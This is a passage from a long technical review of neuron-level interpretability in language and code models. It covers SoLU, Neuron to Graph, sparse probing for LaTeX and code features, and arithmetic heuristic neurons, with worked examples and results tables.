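His correction probably explains why the five high values are identical. Those variants all begin with `.](bjc201`, and if the activation peaks within that opening, it reaches 2.90 before the variants differ. The five would then amount to one test, and nearly all the information would come from the four low values.

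### Models built to have readable neurons

Foote's model uses an activation function called SoLU, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed to make neurons easier to interpret. It multiplies each value in a layer by that value's softmax:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns the layer's values into shares that add up to 1, with larger values getting much larger shares. Each value is then multiplied by its share, so strong neurons suppress weak ones and (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A single 4 among zeros stays almost unchanged, but four 1s shrink to a quarter each. This penalises features that spread thinly over many neurons. The models needed an extra normalisation step to perform well, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that it lets some of the spread-out features back in.

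To test the design, some of the researchers examined random neurons from SoLU models and ordinary models without knowing which was which. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, typically with 20 snippets of text, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60 per cent in the SoLU models. The difference was smaller at 64 layers, where the shares were 33 and 42 per cent.

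Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this measure, because a neuron can have one clear pattern when it activates strongly and several others when it activates weakly. The evaluators also saw few cases where the supposed pattern was present but the neuron was inactive. Such cases matter a lot for mathematical labels. One neuron in these models activates on numbers only when they count people. If its triggers included "40 workers" and "three passengers", a researcher might label it "numbers", and only a counterexample such as "40 degrees" would reveal the mistake. Other neurons respond to the character `<` only in Python, only in chat logs or only in web markup. A researcher who searched only Python files might call the Python neuron a "less than" neuron without learning that it does not respond to the same sign elsewhere.

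### Turning the results into a graph

Nanda also built Neuroscope, a website that shows the texts that most activate each neuron in a range of models. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, used its top 20 texts per neuron to develop the hackathon method into something they could score:

1. In each text, find the token with the highest activation. Starting from that token alone, add the tokens before it one at a time until the activation reaches at least half its original value.
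2. Replace each remaining token with a padding token and calculate its importance, 1 − (activation after replacement ÷ activation before). If the activation falls from 4 to 0.8, the importance is 0.8.
3. Ask DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for substitutes for the important tokens. Keep the variants that preserve at least half the activation.
4. Store the results as a tree, with the activating token first and the required context behind it, working backwards. Unimportant positions become wildcards that match any token.

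On new text, the program checks whether a token and the tokens before it match a path through the tree. If they do, it predicts the activation stored at the end of that path; otherwise it predicts zero. One of the graphs describes a neuron that activates on "except" after any of several words, including "everyone".

Foote and colleagues built a graph for each of the 18,432 neurons in a six-layer SoLU model, which took about 48 hours on one graphics processor. They used ten of each neuron's texts to build the graph and the other ten to test it, and counted a neuron as active when it exceeded half its maximum activation. For comparison, they tried a simple list of tokens that had activated the neuron, and a second list that also required the same five preceding tokens. F1 combines precision and recall into one score that is high only when both are high:

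| Layer | Graph precision | Graph recall | Graph F1 | Token list F1 | Token and context list F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs outperform both lists in every layer, but by layer 5 most of their predicted activations are wrong. Neurons in later layers tend to need longer contexts and respond to more abstract patterns, which ten texts don't cover well. The test is also fairly easy, because every test text came from the neuron's own top 20. Ordinary source files contain far more chances for a false positive, so I expect lower precision there.

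*N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, treated a token as important only if its importance score exceeded 0.75. A token whose removal halved the activation therefore became a wildcard, even though it clearly mattered.

The method seems to suit code because it works better for syntax than for meaning. The earlier version found a neuron for `if` statements with closing brackets. *Neuron to Graph* reports layer 2 neurons for basic import syntax in Go and in Python, and a layer 4 neuron for imports of widely used Python packages. A researcher who looked only at data-science files could easily mistake the layer 4 neuron for a numerical-library neuron. An "equation" neuron would be harder to capture, because the graph matches exact tokens and would have to list every symbol and function an equation might contain.

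### Editing a line of Python

Here is how the steps might work on a formula. The line, the neuron and all the activations are invented:

```python
area = 0.5 * b * h  # triangle area
```

Suppose the neuron's activation peaks at 4.0 on `h`. Deleting the comment should leave it at exactly 4.0, since the comment comes later. If the value changes, the edit has probably altered the tokens before `h`. To test whether the comment matters, we would have to move it to the line above, so that the model processes it before `h`. A rise to 5.0 would suggest that the mention of a triangle contributes to the activation.

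Suppose that during trimming, the neuron's activation is 0.1 on `h` alone, 1.3 on `b * h` and 2.6 on `5 * b * h`. Since 2.6 is more than half of the full line's 4.0, the procedure stops and discards `area = 0.` from the start of the line. But the discarded part accounts for the remaining 1.4, so the assignment or the word "area" may still have some influence. A higher threshold would keep more of the line.

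The other edits are more informative if we apply them to the whole line and read the activation in the same place, on `h` or whatever replaces it:

| Edit | If the activation stays high | If it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Rename `b` and `h` to `w` and `d` | The letters don't matter | The neuron may depend on a familiar formula, or just on the letter `h` |
| Change `0.5` to `0.7` | The triangle formula isn't required | The neuron may depend on that formula, or on the number itself |
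| Replace each `*` with `+` | The neuron may respond to arithmetic expressions in general | It may depend on multiplication, or on the star |
| Write `area = np.prod([0.5, b, h])` | It may respond to products in more than one notation | It may need operators between the variables |
| Write `line = "-" * h` | It may respond to the star, which here repeats a piece of text | It may need numbers on both sides, or something else that this edit removed |

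No single row is enough to identify what a neuron responds to. A neuron that still fires with the new names and the `np.prod` version, but not with the plus signs, would be a good candidate for "multiplication". One that stops firing only when the star is removed probably responds to the star itself.

The edits also have to keep the token boundaries fixed. Many tokenizers treat ` b`, with its leading space, as one token, and replacing it with ` w` usually leaves the other tokens alone. Renaming it `base_width` may add several tokens and shift the later ones, so a fall in activation might not be due to the name's meaning. Even removing the spaces to get `0.5*b*h` changes the token sequence, though the expression is the same in Python. A safe routine is to edit the list of tokens, decode it to text, tokenise the text again and check that only the intended token has changed.

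If the activation peaks on `area` in the comment instead, the first test is to delete the code and keep `# triangle area`. If it stays high, the neuron may respond to prose about geometry, or to comments. If the activation falls, the neuron may need the formula, or it may only need the word `area` to be repeated, since the word also appears in the code. Foote and colleagues found a neuron that responds to unrelated tokens when they belong to a repeated sequence. Code often repeats variable names, so a neuron like that could activate throughout a page of formulas. Renaming the variable `area` to `size` would test for this.

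Changing one token at a time can miss tokens that matter. If either `0.5` or `area` is enough to activate the neuron, removing only one has no effect, so both look irrelevant. Some edits should therefore change two tokens at once. It would also make sense to replace DistilBERT, which was trained on English prose, with a masked code model such as CodeBERT, whose substitutes are more likely to be plausible Python.

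### A second dataset can show a second pattern

Even careful edits start from triggers found in a particular body of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), the top sentences for "neuron 221" suggested a clear label within each dataset, but the label differed from one dataset to the next. The top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described events. In those from novels, characters pulled documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of pockets and cases.

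Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated this with 25 neurons, using ten top sentences at a time from one of four datasets. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' lists, compared with 14 per cent of lists of random sentences. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets. But random directions through the model's internal space did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82 per cent of their lists, so a readable list doesn't show that the unit that produced it is special.

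They offer three explanations. Each dataset covers a narrow and separate part of the language. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. People are also good at seeing patterns, including some that don't exist.

Unusual sentences also appear in many lists. The 1 per cent of Quora sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48 per cent of all top activations. Several neurons had mathematical equations at the top, perhaps because equations are so unlike ordinary Quora questions. But the illusion remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the outliers, so outliers don't fully explain it.

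These "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final summary of a sentence, not feed-forward neurons. No activation function encourages features to line up with those coordinates, so the comparison with random directions may count less against feed-forward neurons. The warning about datasets still applies, since feed-forward neurons can be polysemantic too.

Searching only one kind of text is particularly likely to produce a misleading label when the model learned from both web text and Python. Suppose a neuron activates at 6 on quantities in recipes and at 4 on formulas. Python files contain hardly any recipes, so its top 50 triggers there might all be formulas, and "math" would look like a safe label even though the top 50 on web text might all be recipes. CodeGen learned from both kinds of text, but Haider and colleagues searched it only with source code. Their "math" neuron could respond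 more strongly to a second pattern in prose, which the search could not have found.

Searching a mixture of the two isn't enough either, because the recipes would push the formulas off the list. A better method is to collect separate sets of triggers from Python, other code, scientific writing and ordinary prose, and compare their activation values as well as their topics. If the formulas reach an activation of 4 and nothing in the other sets exceeds 0.5, the label becomes much more believable.

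### Gated neurons have four kinds of activation

The gated neurons of most current models complicate the search further, because their activation, Swish(x · k) × (x · g), depends on two numbers. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for examining such neurons, call x · k the gate value and x · g the in value. Swish is slightly below zero for negative inputs, so the four combinations of signs behave differently:

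| Gate value | In value | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 |

An ordinary list of triggers would include only the first of the four rows. Adding the most negative activations would bring in the second row, but the activations in the last two would still be too small to appear.

Small activations can contain the clearest pattern. Gerstner and Schütze studied a final-layer neuron in OLMo-7B, a general model trained on English and programming languages, whose output weights raise the probability of the word "again". They found no obvious pattern in the text when the neuron's gate value and its other value are both positive. When only the gate value is positive (67.7 per cent of cases), the strongest examples usually come before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The connection with "again" appears only when both values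 are negative, for example after "once". Those activations never exceed 1.58, while the neuron's extremes are 3.48 and −5.12, so a list of the strongest activations would have missed them.

The researchers chose this one neuron as a demonstration, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is. But a formula could be hidden in the same way. Gerstner and Schütze handle this by collecting 16 texts for each combination of signs and reporting how often each combination occurs, which is extra work but probably worthwhile.

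The trimming and editing steps would also need a small change. If replacing `*` with `+` moves the activation from 5.72 to −5.72, a program that only checks whether the activation stays above half its original value will record that the neuron has switched off, when it is just as active but has the opposite effect. Recording the gate and in values separately would show that the edit reversed the sign of one and left the other unchanged.

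## Searching with labelled examples: LaTeX, comments and number tokens

Reading and editing a neuron's triggers helps a researcher find the concept it responds to. A researcher who already has a concept in mind, such as equations, can instead label every token in a body of text as inside an equation or not, record the activations of all the neurons, and look for the neurons that best predict the label. The labels also cover text on which a neuron is inactive, so the researcher can estimate the neuron's recall, which isn't possible from a list of triggers.

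Two studies from May 2023 searched for neurons using labels close to mathematics. One looked in general models for neurons that respond to LaTeX and programming languages. The other looked for neurons that respond to Java numbers and strings, and most of its models were code models. The models in both studies are small by current standards, but newer work on code models uses much the same method and has the same problems.

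### From labels to a single neuron

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probes in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. An ordinary linear probe can combine every activation in a layer, while a sparse probe can use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron's activation. If the fitted formula is 2a − 3, where a is that activation, the probe predicts "equation" whenever a exceeds 1.5.

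The simplest way to choose the neuron is by mean difference, its average activation on labelled tokens minus its average on the others. A neuron that averages 1.4 inside equations and 0.2 elsewhere scores 1.2. At k = 1, this method worked as well as the more elaborate ones Gurnee and colleagues tried. It took 0.3 seconds, compared with 53 seconds for a search designed to find the best possible combination.

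The researchers ran the search on seven Pythia models, which are general-purpose models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. Pythia was trained on the Pile, the collection also used in the first stage of CodeGen-Mono's training, so its training data included both scientific papers and source code. They tested over 100 features on text that the probes had not been trained on.

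The best single neuron in the best layer reached an average F1 of about 0.83 across all models and features. A random neuron reached 0.57, so a middling score is weak evidence that a neuron has anything to do with the feature. Using eight neurons raised the score to about 0.9. No single neuron detected some features well. For example, a probe needed about 1,024 neurons to recognise false factual statements with 90 per cent accuracy.

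### The LaTeX features

For the LaTeX search, Gurnee and colleagues took the first 1,024 tokens of 4,486 papers from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, and labelled them automatically with text-matching patterns and a simple parser. They count 14 features in one table and name 12 in another:

| What the label marks | Features |
|---|---|
| Mathematical text | any mathematics, inline mathematics, displayed mathematics |
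| Parts of a formula | superscript, subscript, fraction, numerator, denominator |
| Parts of a paper | title, author, abstract, reference |

The labels cover the contents of a construction but not the markers around it. In `x_{ij}`, the tokens for `ij` are labelled as a subscript and `_{` is not, so a neuron that detects only the opening marker would match the labels poorly.

About 26 per cent of the sampled tokens were positive examples. A probe that labelled every token positive would therefore have a precision of 0.26, a recall of 1 and a baseline F1 of 0.41. Gurnee and colleagues plot the best single-neuron score for each feature, but the only LaTeX score they discuss in the text is for paper titles, which one neuron detected with an F1 above 0.95.

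When the researchers counted that neuron's activations, fewer than half were in paper titles and the rest were in section titles, so it was not specific to paper titles. The score did not reveal this because titles are rare. Suppose a collection of papers contains 1,000 title tokens and a million other tokens, and a neuron activates on 950 of the title tokens and 0.1 per cent of the others. Tested on the 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 random others, it makes about one false positive and has an F1 of 0.97. In the full collection it makes 1,000 false positives, so its precision is only 49 per cent.

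Formulas are rare in Python comments, so a neuron could easily score well at detecting them on a balanced sample and still activate mostly on something else. This is less of a problem for a neuron that detects formulas in LaTeX, because mathematics is common in arXiv papers.

### What the errors suggest about a neuron

High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things, while low recall with high precision suggests that it responds to something narrower. Gurnee and colleagues show one verb neuron of each sort in Pythia 6.9B, neither of which matches a standard grammatical category. A neuron in layer 8 activates on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. A neuron in layer 9 activates on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones.

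Precision and recall alone can't distinguish a broad neuron from a polysemantic one. Suppose a neuron activates on 950 of 1,000 equation tokens and on 1,450 tokens elsewhere, so its recall is 95 per cent and its precision is 40 per cent. Someone has to read those 1,450 tokens in context. If they come from chemical formulas and tables of measurements, "technical notation" may be a good label, but if they come from recipes and football reports, the neuron is polysemantic. If a neuron instead had a precision of 97 per cent and a recall of 20 per cent, it would make sense to check whether it activates only on subscripts.

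A concept can also be spread over several neurons in more than one way. If the best single neuron detects equations poorly but three together do well, each might respond to one kind of equation, or all three might be polysemantic, with only equations in common. Checking whether they activate together helps distinguish these cases. Gurnee and colleagues did this for athletes and found that each athlete activated only the neuron for their sport.

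Larger models may split a concept among more specialised neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and online posts written in capitals for emphasis. If equations split in the same way, the best "equation" neuron in a large model could score lower than the best one in a small model, even though the large model represents equations in more detail.

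### Choosing the negative examples

A probe learns whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones, so the choice of negatives largely decides which concept it finds. For a search whose positive examples are tokens inside equations in scientific papers, the options might look like this:

| Negative examples | Neurons that could score well |
|---|---|
| Random tokens from web pages | Neurons for equations, for LaTeX or for scientific papers |
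| Prose from the same papers | Neurons for equations or for LaTeX |
| Citations, tables and other non-mathematical LaTeX from those papers | Neurons for equations or for mathematics as a topic |

If the negatives are random web tokens, a neuron that is active throughout every scientific paper looks like an excellent equation neuron. The last choice rules out that neuron and the general LaTeX neuron, but none of its negatives is prose about mathematics, so a neuron that activates on "the arithmetic mean" as well as on equations would pass. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about searching for neurons that respond to politicians. If the negatives are random tokens, the search may find a neuron for people's names, and if they are all names of people outside politics, it may find one for politics in general. I think it is safest to mix all the kinds of negatives and report the errors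 on each kind separately.

In the LaTeX experiments, every negative came from an arXiv paper, which ruled out neurons that merely detect papers. For features with a natural opposite, such as numerators and denominators, half the negatives came from that opposite, which lowers the score of neurons that respond to both. Suppose a neuron activates on everything inside a fraction, and the test has 200 numerator tokens and 200 negatives. If all the negatives are random and 2 per cent of them happen to be in denominators, the neuron makes four errors and its F1 for "numerator" is 0.99. If 100 of the negatives are denominator tokens and the other 100 are random, it makes 102 errors and its F1 drops to 0.80.

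Even carefully chosen negative examples can't cover everything a neuron might respond to. Gurnee and colleagues also searched for neurons that detect 21 two-word phrases, including "prime factors" and "second derivative". For each phrase, they collected 2,000 short texts that ended in it, 4,000 that ended in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended in its second word preceded by a different word. Many single neurons separated the phrase from the negatives almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text they also activated for a variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", the start of "International Covenant".

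In the phrase data, single feed-forward neurons in the early layers of Pythia 1B predicted the phrases better than random combinations of neurons did. The BERT coordinates that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined, by contrast, did no better than random directions. The Pythia result is encouraging for people who study neurons, because individual neurons in those layers seem to be meaningful units even when each has several meanings.

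### Programming-language neurons and code comments

The search for programming languages used 5,397 extracts from GitHub files in nine languages, from Python and Go to HTML. Gurnee and colleagues gave each extract one label, skipped its first 50 tokens (often a licence notice) and averaged each neuron's activation over the rest. Afterwards they recorded the best neurons token by token. A neuron in layer 6 of Pythia 1B, for example, activates on `return` in Go but not in other languages that use the same keyword. (In Llama 3.1, *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* later found language-specific neurons for most languages but not for Java or C#.)

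The token-by-token recordings also showed that many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments, which can't be seen from file-level labels. If comments make up 20 per cent of a Go file's tokens and a Go neuron activates on all the others, it still identifies the file correctly, but its recall over the tokens is only 80 per cent, so "Go statements" would describe it better than "Go".

This complicates the search for neurons that respond to mathematics in comments. A neuron that activates on `b * h` in a statement may be inactive on the same expression in a comment because it depends on the surrounding code, not on multiplication. Researchers could miss that neuron if they take all their formulas from comments, and would label it too broadly if they take them all from statements.

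Gurnee and colleagues then set some of these neurons to zero on every token. The model's loss, which measures its prediction error, rose clearly on text in the neuron's own language or document type and hardly changed elsewhere. This is good evidence that the neurons matter for their own contexts, because general disruption would have raised the loss everywhere. In the figures they give, which are for French neurons, zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model but only 0.2 per cent in the largest. A single neuron evidently matters much less in a model with half a million of them, and today's large models have even more.

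### Averaging over a comment

Gurnee and colleagues mention Python comments as an example of a concept that covers many tokens, though they didn't include comments among their labels. One way to handle such a concept is to average each neuron's activation over the whole comment and give the average to the probe. Here are three invented neurons on the comment `# arithmetic mean of scores`, with one token per word:

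| Neuron | `#` | `arithmetic` | `mean` | `of` | `scores` | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Neuron A might respond to comments, B to the hash sign and C to mathematical words, but a probe given only their average activations can't distinguish them. Using the maximum instead separates A from the other two, but not B from C. The average also depends on the comment's length. In a 20-token comment with one hash sign, B's average would fall to 0.5, while A's would stay at 2.

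*NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a system for explaining polysemantic neurons, describes a neuron that could easily cause this confusion. It lists more than a dozen explanations for the neuron, including words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", the `#` symbol, and the start of a comment line in code. On a comment like `# Compute the average`, the neuron could be responding to the word, the symbol or the position. In all three cases, averaging its activation over the comment would make "mathematical comment" look like a natural label.

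Researchers now working on code models must also choose where to read activations. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes two common options: averaging over all the tokens of the model's response, or reading only the last one. Attention can bring the last token information from everything before it, but its activations don't show where that information came from. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also tests probes that read every code token in order, partly to see whether they can locate a faulty line. A search for neurons that respond to mathematical comments needs the same detail, because it has to identify which tokens activate the neuron.

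### Number, string and text neurons in Java

Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023) describe their paper *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models* as the first neuron-level analysis of models of source code. They compared CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXCoder, two CodeGPT models (one trained on Java and one on Python), and the English models BERT and RoBERTa. Their "neurons" are the 768 output coordinates of each layer, counting the initial token embeddings as layer 0, which makes 13 × 768 = 9,984 per model. Like the BERT coordinates, these are not feed-forward neurons.

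The task closest to mathematics was sorting Java tokens into classes. Probes on GraphCodeBERT were at first 99 per cent accurate, but that figure was misleading because a probe could score well by memorising each token's class. Java files repeat the same tokens constantly, and an equals sign always belongs to the same class. Sharma and colleagues ran a control task in which they gave every distinct token a random class. Probes can learn these labels only by memorising them, and they still scored 78 per cent.

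They therefore removed tokens whose class is never in doubt and kept six classes: identifiers, keywords, strings, modifiers, types and numbers. Accuracy fell to 88 per cent on the real task and to 16 per cent on the control, which is about chance for six classes. The new task is much more trustworthy, but it no longer includes the equals sign, so it tests for numbers in code rather than for equations.

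To find the coordinates that mattered, they trained a probe on all 9,984 and ranked them by the size of the weights that the probe assigned. Then they looked at the words that activated the top ones most:

| Model | Layer and coordinate | What activates it | Their reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT-Python | 5, 519 | 79, 104, 78, 118, 99 | Number neuron |
| CodeGPT-Java | 5, 305 | identity, break, interval, unit, class | Text neuron, or several concepts in one |
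| CodeBERT | 7, 717 | Strings, and a parenthesis | String neuron, perhaps with noise |
| CodeBERT | 0, 47 | Positive on numbers, negative on identifiers | Polysemantic |

Sharma and colleagues call the first of these their cleanest example of a monosemantic neuron. But five words are very little evidence, and these five are all whole numbers between 78 and 118. Each is also the code for a letter in ASCII, the standard numbering of characters (79 is O and 104 is h), so they could have come from a list of character codes. We would need to know the activation on `0`, `3.14` and `1e-6` before accepting the label "number". The coordinate in the last row is positive for numbers and negative for identifiers, so it may represent a single distinction between the two.

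### What 95 per cent redundancy means

Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the neurons are redundant for their tasks. They kept only the top-ranked coordinates, trained a new probe on those, and compared its accuracy on the Java tokens with that of the full probe:

| Model | Accuracy with all 9,984 | Coordinates kept | Accuracy with those |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.61% | 49 | 79.31% |
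| RoBERTa | 85.93% | 229 | 87.35% |
| CodeBERT | 88.63% | 409 | 87.01% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 88.38% | 209 | 88.48% |
| UniXCoder | 84.02% | 29 | 83.48% |
| CodeGPT-Java | 85.44% | 369 | 82.25% |
| CodeGPT-Python | 80.25% | 49 | 80.10% |

The discarded coordinates are still in the model, which may need them to predict code even though the probe doesn't. Some of the gains probably arise because the full probe fits noise, as it has almost 10,000 inputs and only 12,000 training examples. The claim also means little for matching search queries to code, one of the three other tasks. That task has two possible answers, and the full probes scored between 47 and 54 per cent, so close to chance that matching them with fewer inputs isn't hard.

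The more important finding for the number neuron is that several different subsets did about as well as the full set. Information about token classes is present in many places, and the ranking identifies one set of coordinates from which a probe can read it. A coordinate with a low rank may still carry information about numbers. If 20 coordinates carry the same signal, the probe can spread its weight over all of them or put most of it on one, which would produce quite different rankings. Coordinate 519 may well be a number neuron, but singling it out would require showing that the other coordinates detect numbers less well, or that the model depends on this one in particular.

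Much of the information is already in the token embeddings, before the model has done any processing. Probes that used only the 768 coordinates of these embeddings scored 88.53 per cent on GraphCodeBERT and 94.51 per cent on UniXCoder, higher in both cases than probes that used all the layers. When probes used every coordinate in every layer, they also scored higher on RoBERTa, which was trained on English, than on UniXCoder and both CodeGPT models. The embeddings of `79` and `104` are presumably similar because both are numbers, and later layers can carry that similarity forward. We may therefore learn very little from a number neuron in layer 5 about how the model handles quantities. A better label would separate uses that look the same, such as the 3 in `x * 3` and the 3 in `items[3]`.

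*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that probes built on sparse autoencoder features did not consistently beat simpler baselines in difficult conditions, according to Subhash and Josh's summary in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*. This gives less reason to expect that switching to such dictionary features will gather scattered information into one unit.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

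Recent probes look for properties that are harder to read off a token's spelling. *TypeProbe* (2026) looks for types in code models, and *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tests whether a probe on Qwen3-4B, a general model, can predict if a program will work before the model has written any of it. Long prompts might describe harder problems, so the probe could succeed just by detecting prompt length. After the researchers removed the part of the signal that length could account for, the probe still scored 0.842, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Length alone scored 0.657. A search for equation neurons could control for the number of symbols in a line in the same way.

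None of this shows that the model uses the information. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that even if a probe can recover an answer from the model's internal state, the rest of the model may not be able to. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that predicted a person's gender, their occupation or whether they were alive, but removing one of these neurons had very little effect on the model's answers to the same questions. The model may have computed the fact earlier, or other neurons may have made up for the loss.

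The best recent evidence on comments, from *Inside Out* (Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed, 2025), includes interventions. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the internal states of three models with 32 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-Coder. The classifiers recognised Java comments with high accuracy, and most accurately Javadocs, the comments that document whole classes and methods. The researchers then shifted the internal states in either direction along the "comment" direction while the models translated, completed or revised code. Performance changed by between −90 and +67 per cent, depending on the model and the task, so the "comment" direction affects what the models write.

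The "comment" direction may be misnamed, because it may represent describing code in words, whether or not a comment is present. When Imani and colleagues gave the models the same code with ten different instructions, the direction was most active for summarising the code and least active for completing it. A summary, like a comment, describes code in English. The direction also spans the whole internal state rather than belonging to any one neuron, and it covers comments on every subject. To test whether the models represent mathematical comments separately, one could train the same classifier with comments that explain a formula as positive examples and other comments of similar length as negative examples.

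## Arithmetic neurons tested on equations, word problems and Python

A neuron that detects numbers in Java code may play no part in calculation. To find neurons that help a model work out an answer, researchers give it problems with numerical answers, change its activations, and measure how the probability of the correct answer changes. Several groups have done this since 2024, and one wrote the same arithmetic problems as equations, as word problems and as Python. All of the groups studied general-purpose models, mostly from the Llama 3 family.

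### Replacing one activation at a time

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a model that answer prompts such as `226 - 68 =`. They examined Llama3-8B in most detail and repeated the main experiments on three other models. For each of the four basic operations, they used 100 prompts to find the important parts and another 100 to test them. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly.

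Their main tool was activation patching, which works like resampling ablation. They replaced one activation at a time with its value from a second prompt that has a different answer, such as `21 + 17 =`. If that activation matters to the answer, 158 should become less likely and 38 more likely. A single score, the indirect effect, combines the two changes:

IE = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

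Here r is the correct answer (158), r′ is the other prompt's answer (38), and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the replacement. Suppose the replacement lowers the probability of 158 from 0.6 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The first term is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2 and the second is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, so the score is 1.25.

Both terms are relative changes, so a small change in a tiny probability can dominate the score. If 158 stayed at 0.6 while 38 rose from 0.0001 to 0.001, the score would be 4.5, although the model's answer would hardly have changed. Nikankin and colleagues also applied the formula to logits (the model's scores before it converts them to probabilities) and found the same components at the top, which is reassuring.

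In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feed-forward blocks from layer 16 onwards produce the answer. Few of the neurons in those blocks had a large effect. Keeping the top 200 in each layer, about 1.5 per cent, and setting the rest to their averages preserved most of the signal for the correct answer. The top neurons varied with the operation. When two operations were compared, on average only 54 per cent of the neurons that were in the top set for at least one were in the top set for both.

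### Ranges, remainders and digits

To see what the top neurons respond to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each one's activation for pairs of numbers from 0 to 300. Many of the plots showed a recognisable pattern:

| Pattern | An example of what activates the neuron |
|---|---|
| Range | A result between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | An even first number |
| Digits | A number with 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
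| Identical numbers | Any number minus itself |
| Several results | Divisions whose answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

The range example is neuron 12439 in layer 24, which is highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Its value vector also raises the scores of the tokens for those numbers, including 158.

Several such neurons together can determine the answer to a problem, though no single one can. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 and another for results ending in 8 would together favour 158, 168 and 178. A third, for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, would single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", rather than a step-by-step algorithm or a memorised table of answers.

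They assigned the labels automatically. For a pattern that fitted k prompts, they took the k prompts that activated the neuron most and gave the neuron the label if at least 60 per cent of them fitted the pattern. For patterns in the result, they ranked the prompts by activation multiplied by how strongly the neuron's value vector promotes the correct answer. Because the number of prompts taken equals the number that fit the pattern, the percentage is both the neuron's precision and its recall, though only on arithmetic prompts. For each operation, 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons matched at least one pattern.

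Nikankin and colleagues tested the labels with two knockout experiments, setting activations to zero in both:

- **By pattern.** They switched off every neuron with a given label, then tested 100 prompts that fit the pattern and 100 that don't. On the prompts that fit, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent. It generally fell less on the others.
- **By prompt.** For each prompt, they listed all the patterns it fits and switched off the neurons that matched those patterns best. This did far more damage than switching off equally many neurons for patterns the prompt doesn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

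Removing one pattern has a limited effect because the others still support the right answer. Some neurons also don't respond to all the prompts their label covers. The second experiment has a demanding control because the comparison neurons also matter for arithmetic, but not for that particular problem. This experiment also helps explain why Li and Subramani found that different addition problems share only a small core of neurons, since 226 + 68 and 31 + 12 fit different patterns.

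In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared zeroing selected neurons with zeroing random ones, a simpler control that the NumPy experiment lacked. When they zeroed the 320 neurons in Llama3-8B with the highest indirect effects on addition, accuracy fell from 92.0 to 0.3 per cent. Zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1 per cent, averaged over three sets.

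But when Du and colleagues tried to label those 320 neurons using the prompts that activated them most strongly, only 66 matched a pattern. They tested only patterns in the digits of the result, so this doesn't contradict the 91 per cent. A classifier given all 320 activations identified each digit with over 90 per cent accuracy, so much of the information is probably in neurons that don't fit a simple description.

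### The same sum in three formats

The prompts in these experiments all look like equations, so the neurons might depend on the notation. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this by changing the notation and keeping the calculation. They wrote each problem in three formats, roughly like this (the wording here is invented):

| Format | Prompt | Next token |
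|---|---|---|
| Equation | `17 + 25 =` | `42` |
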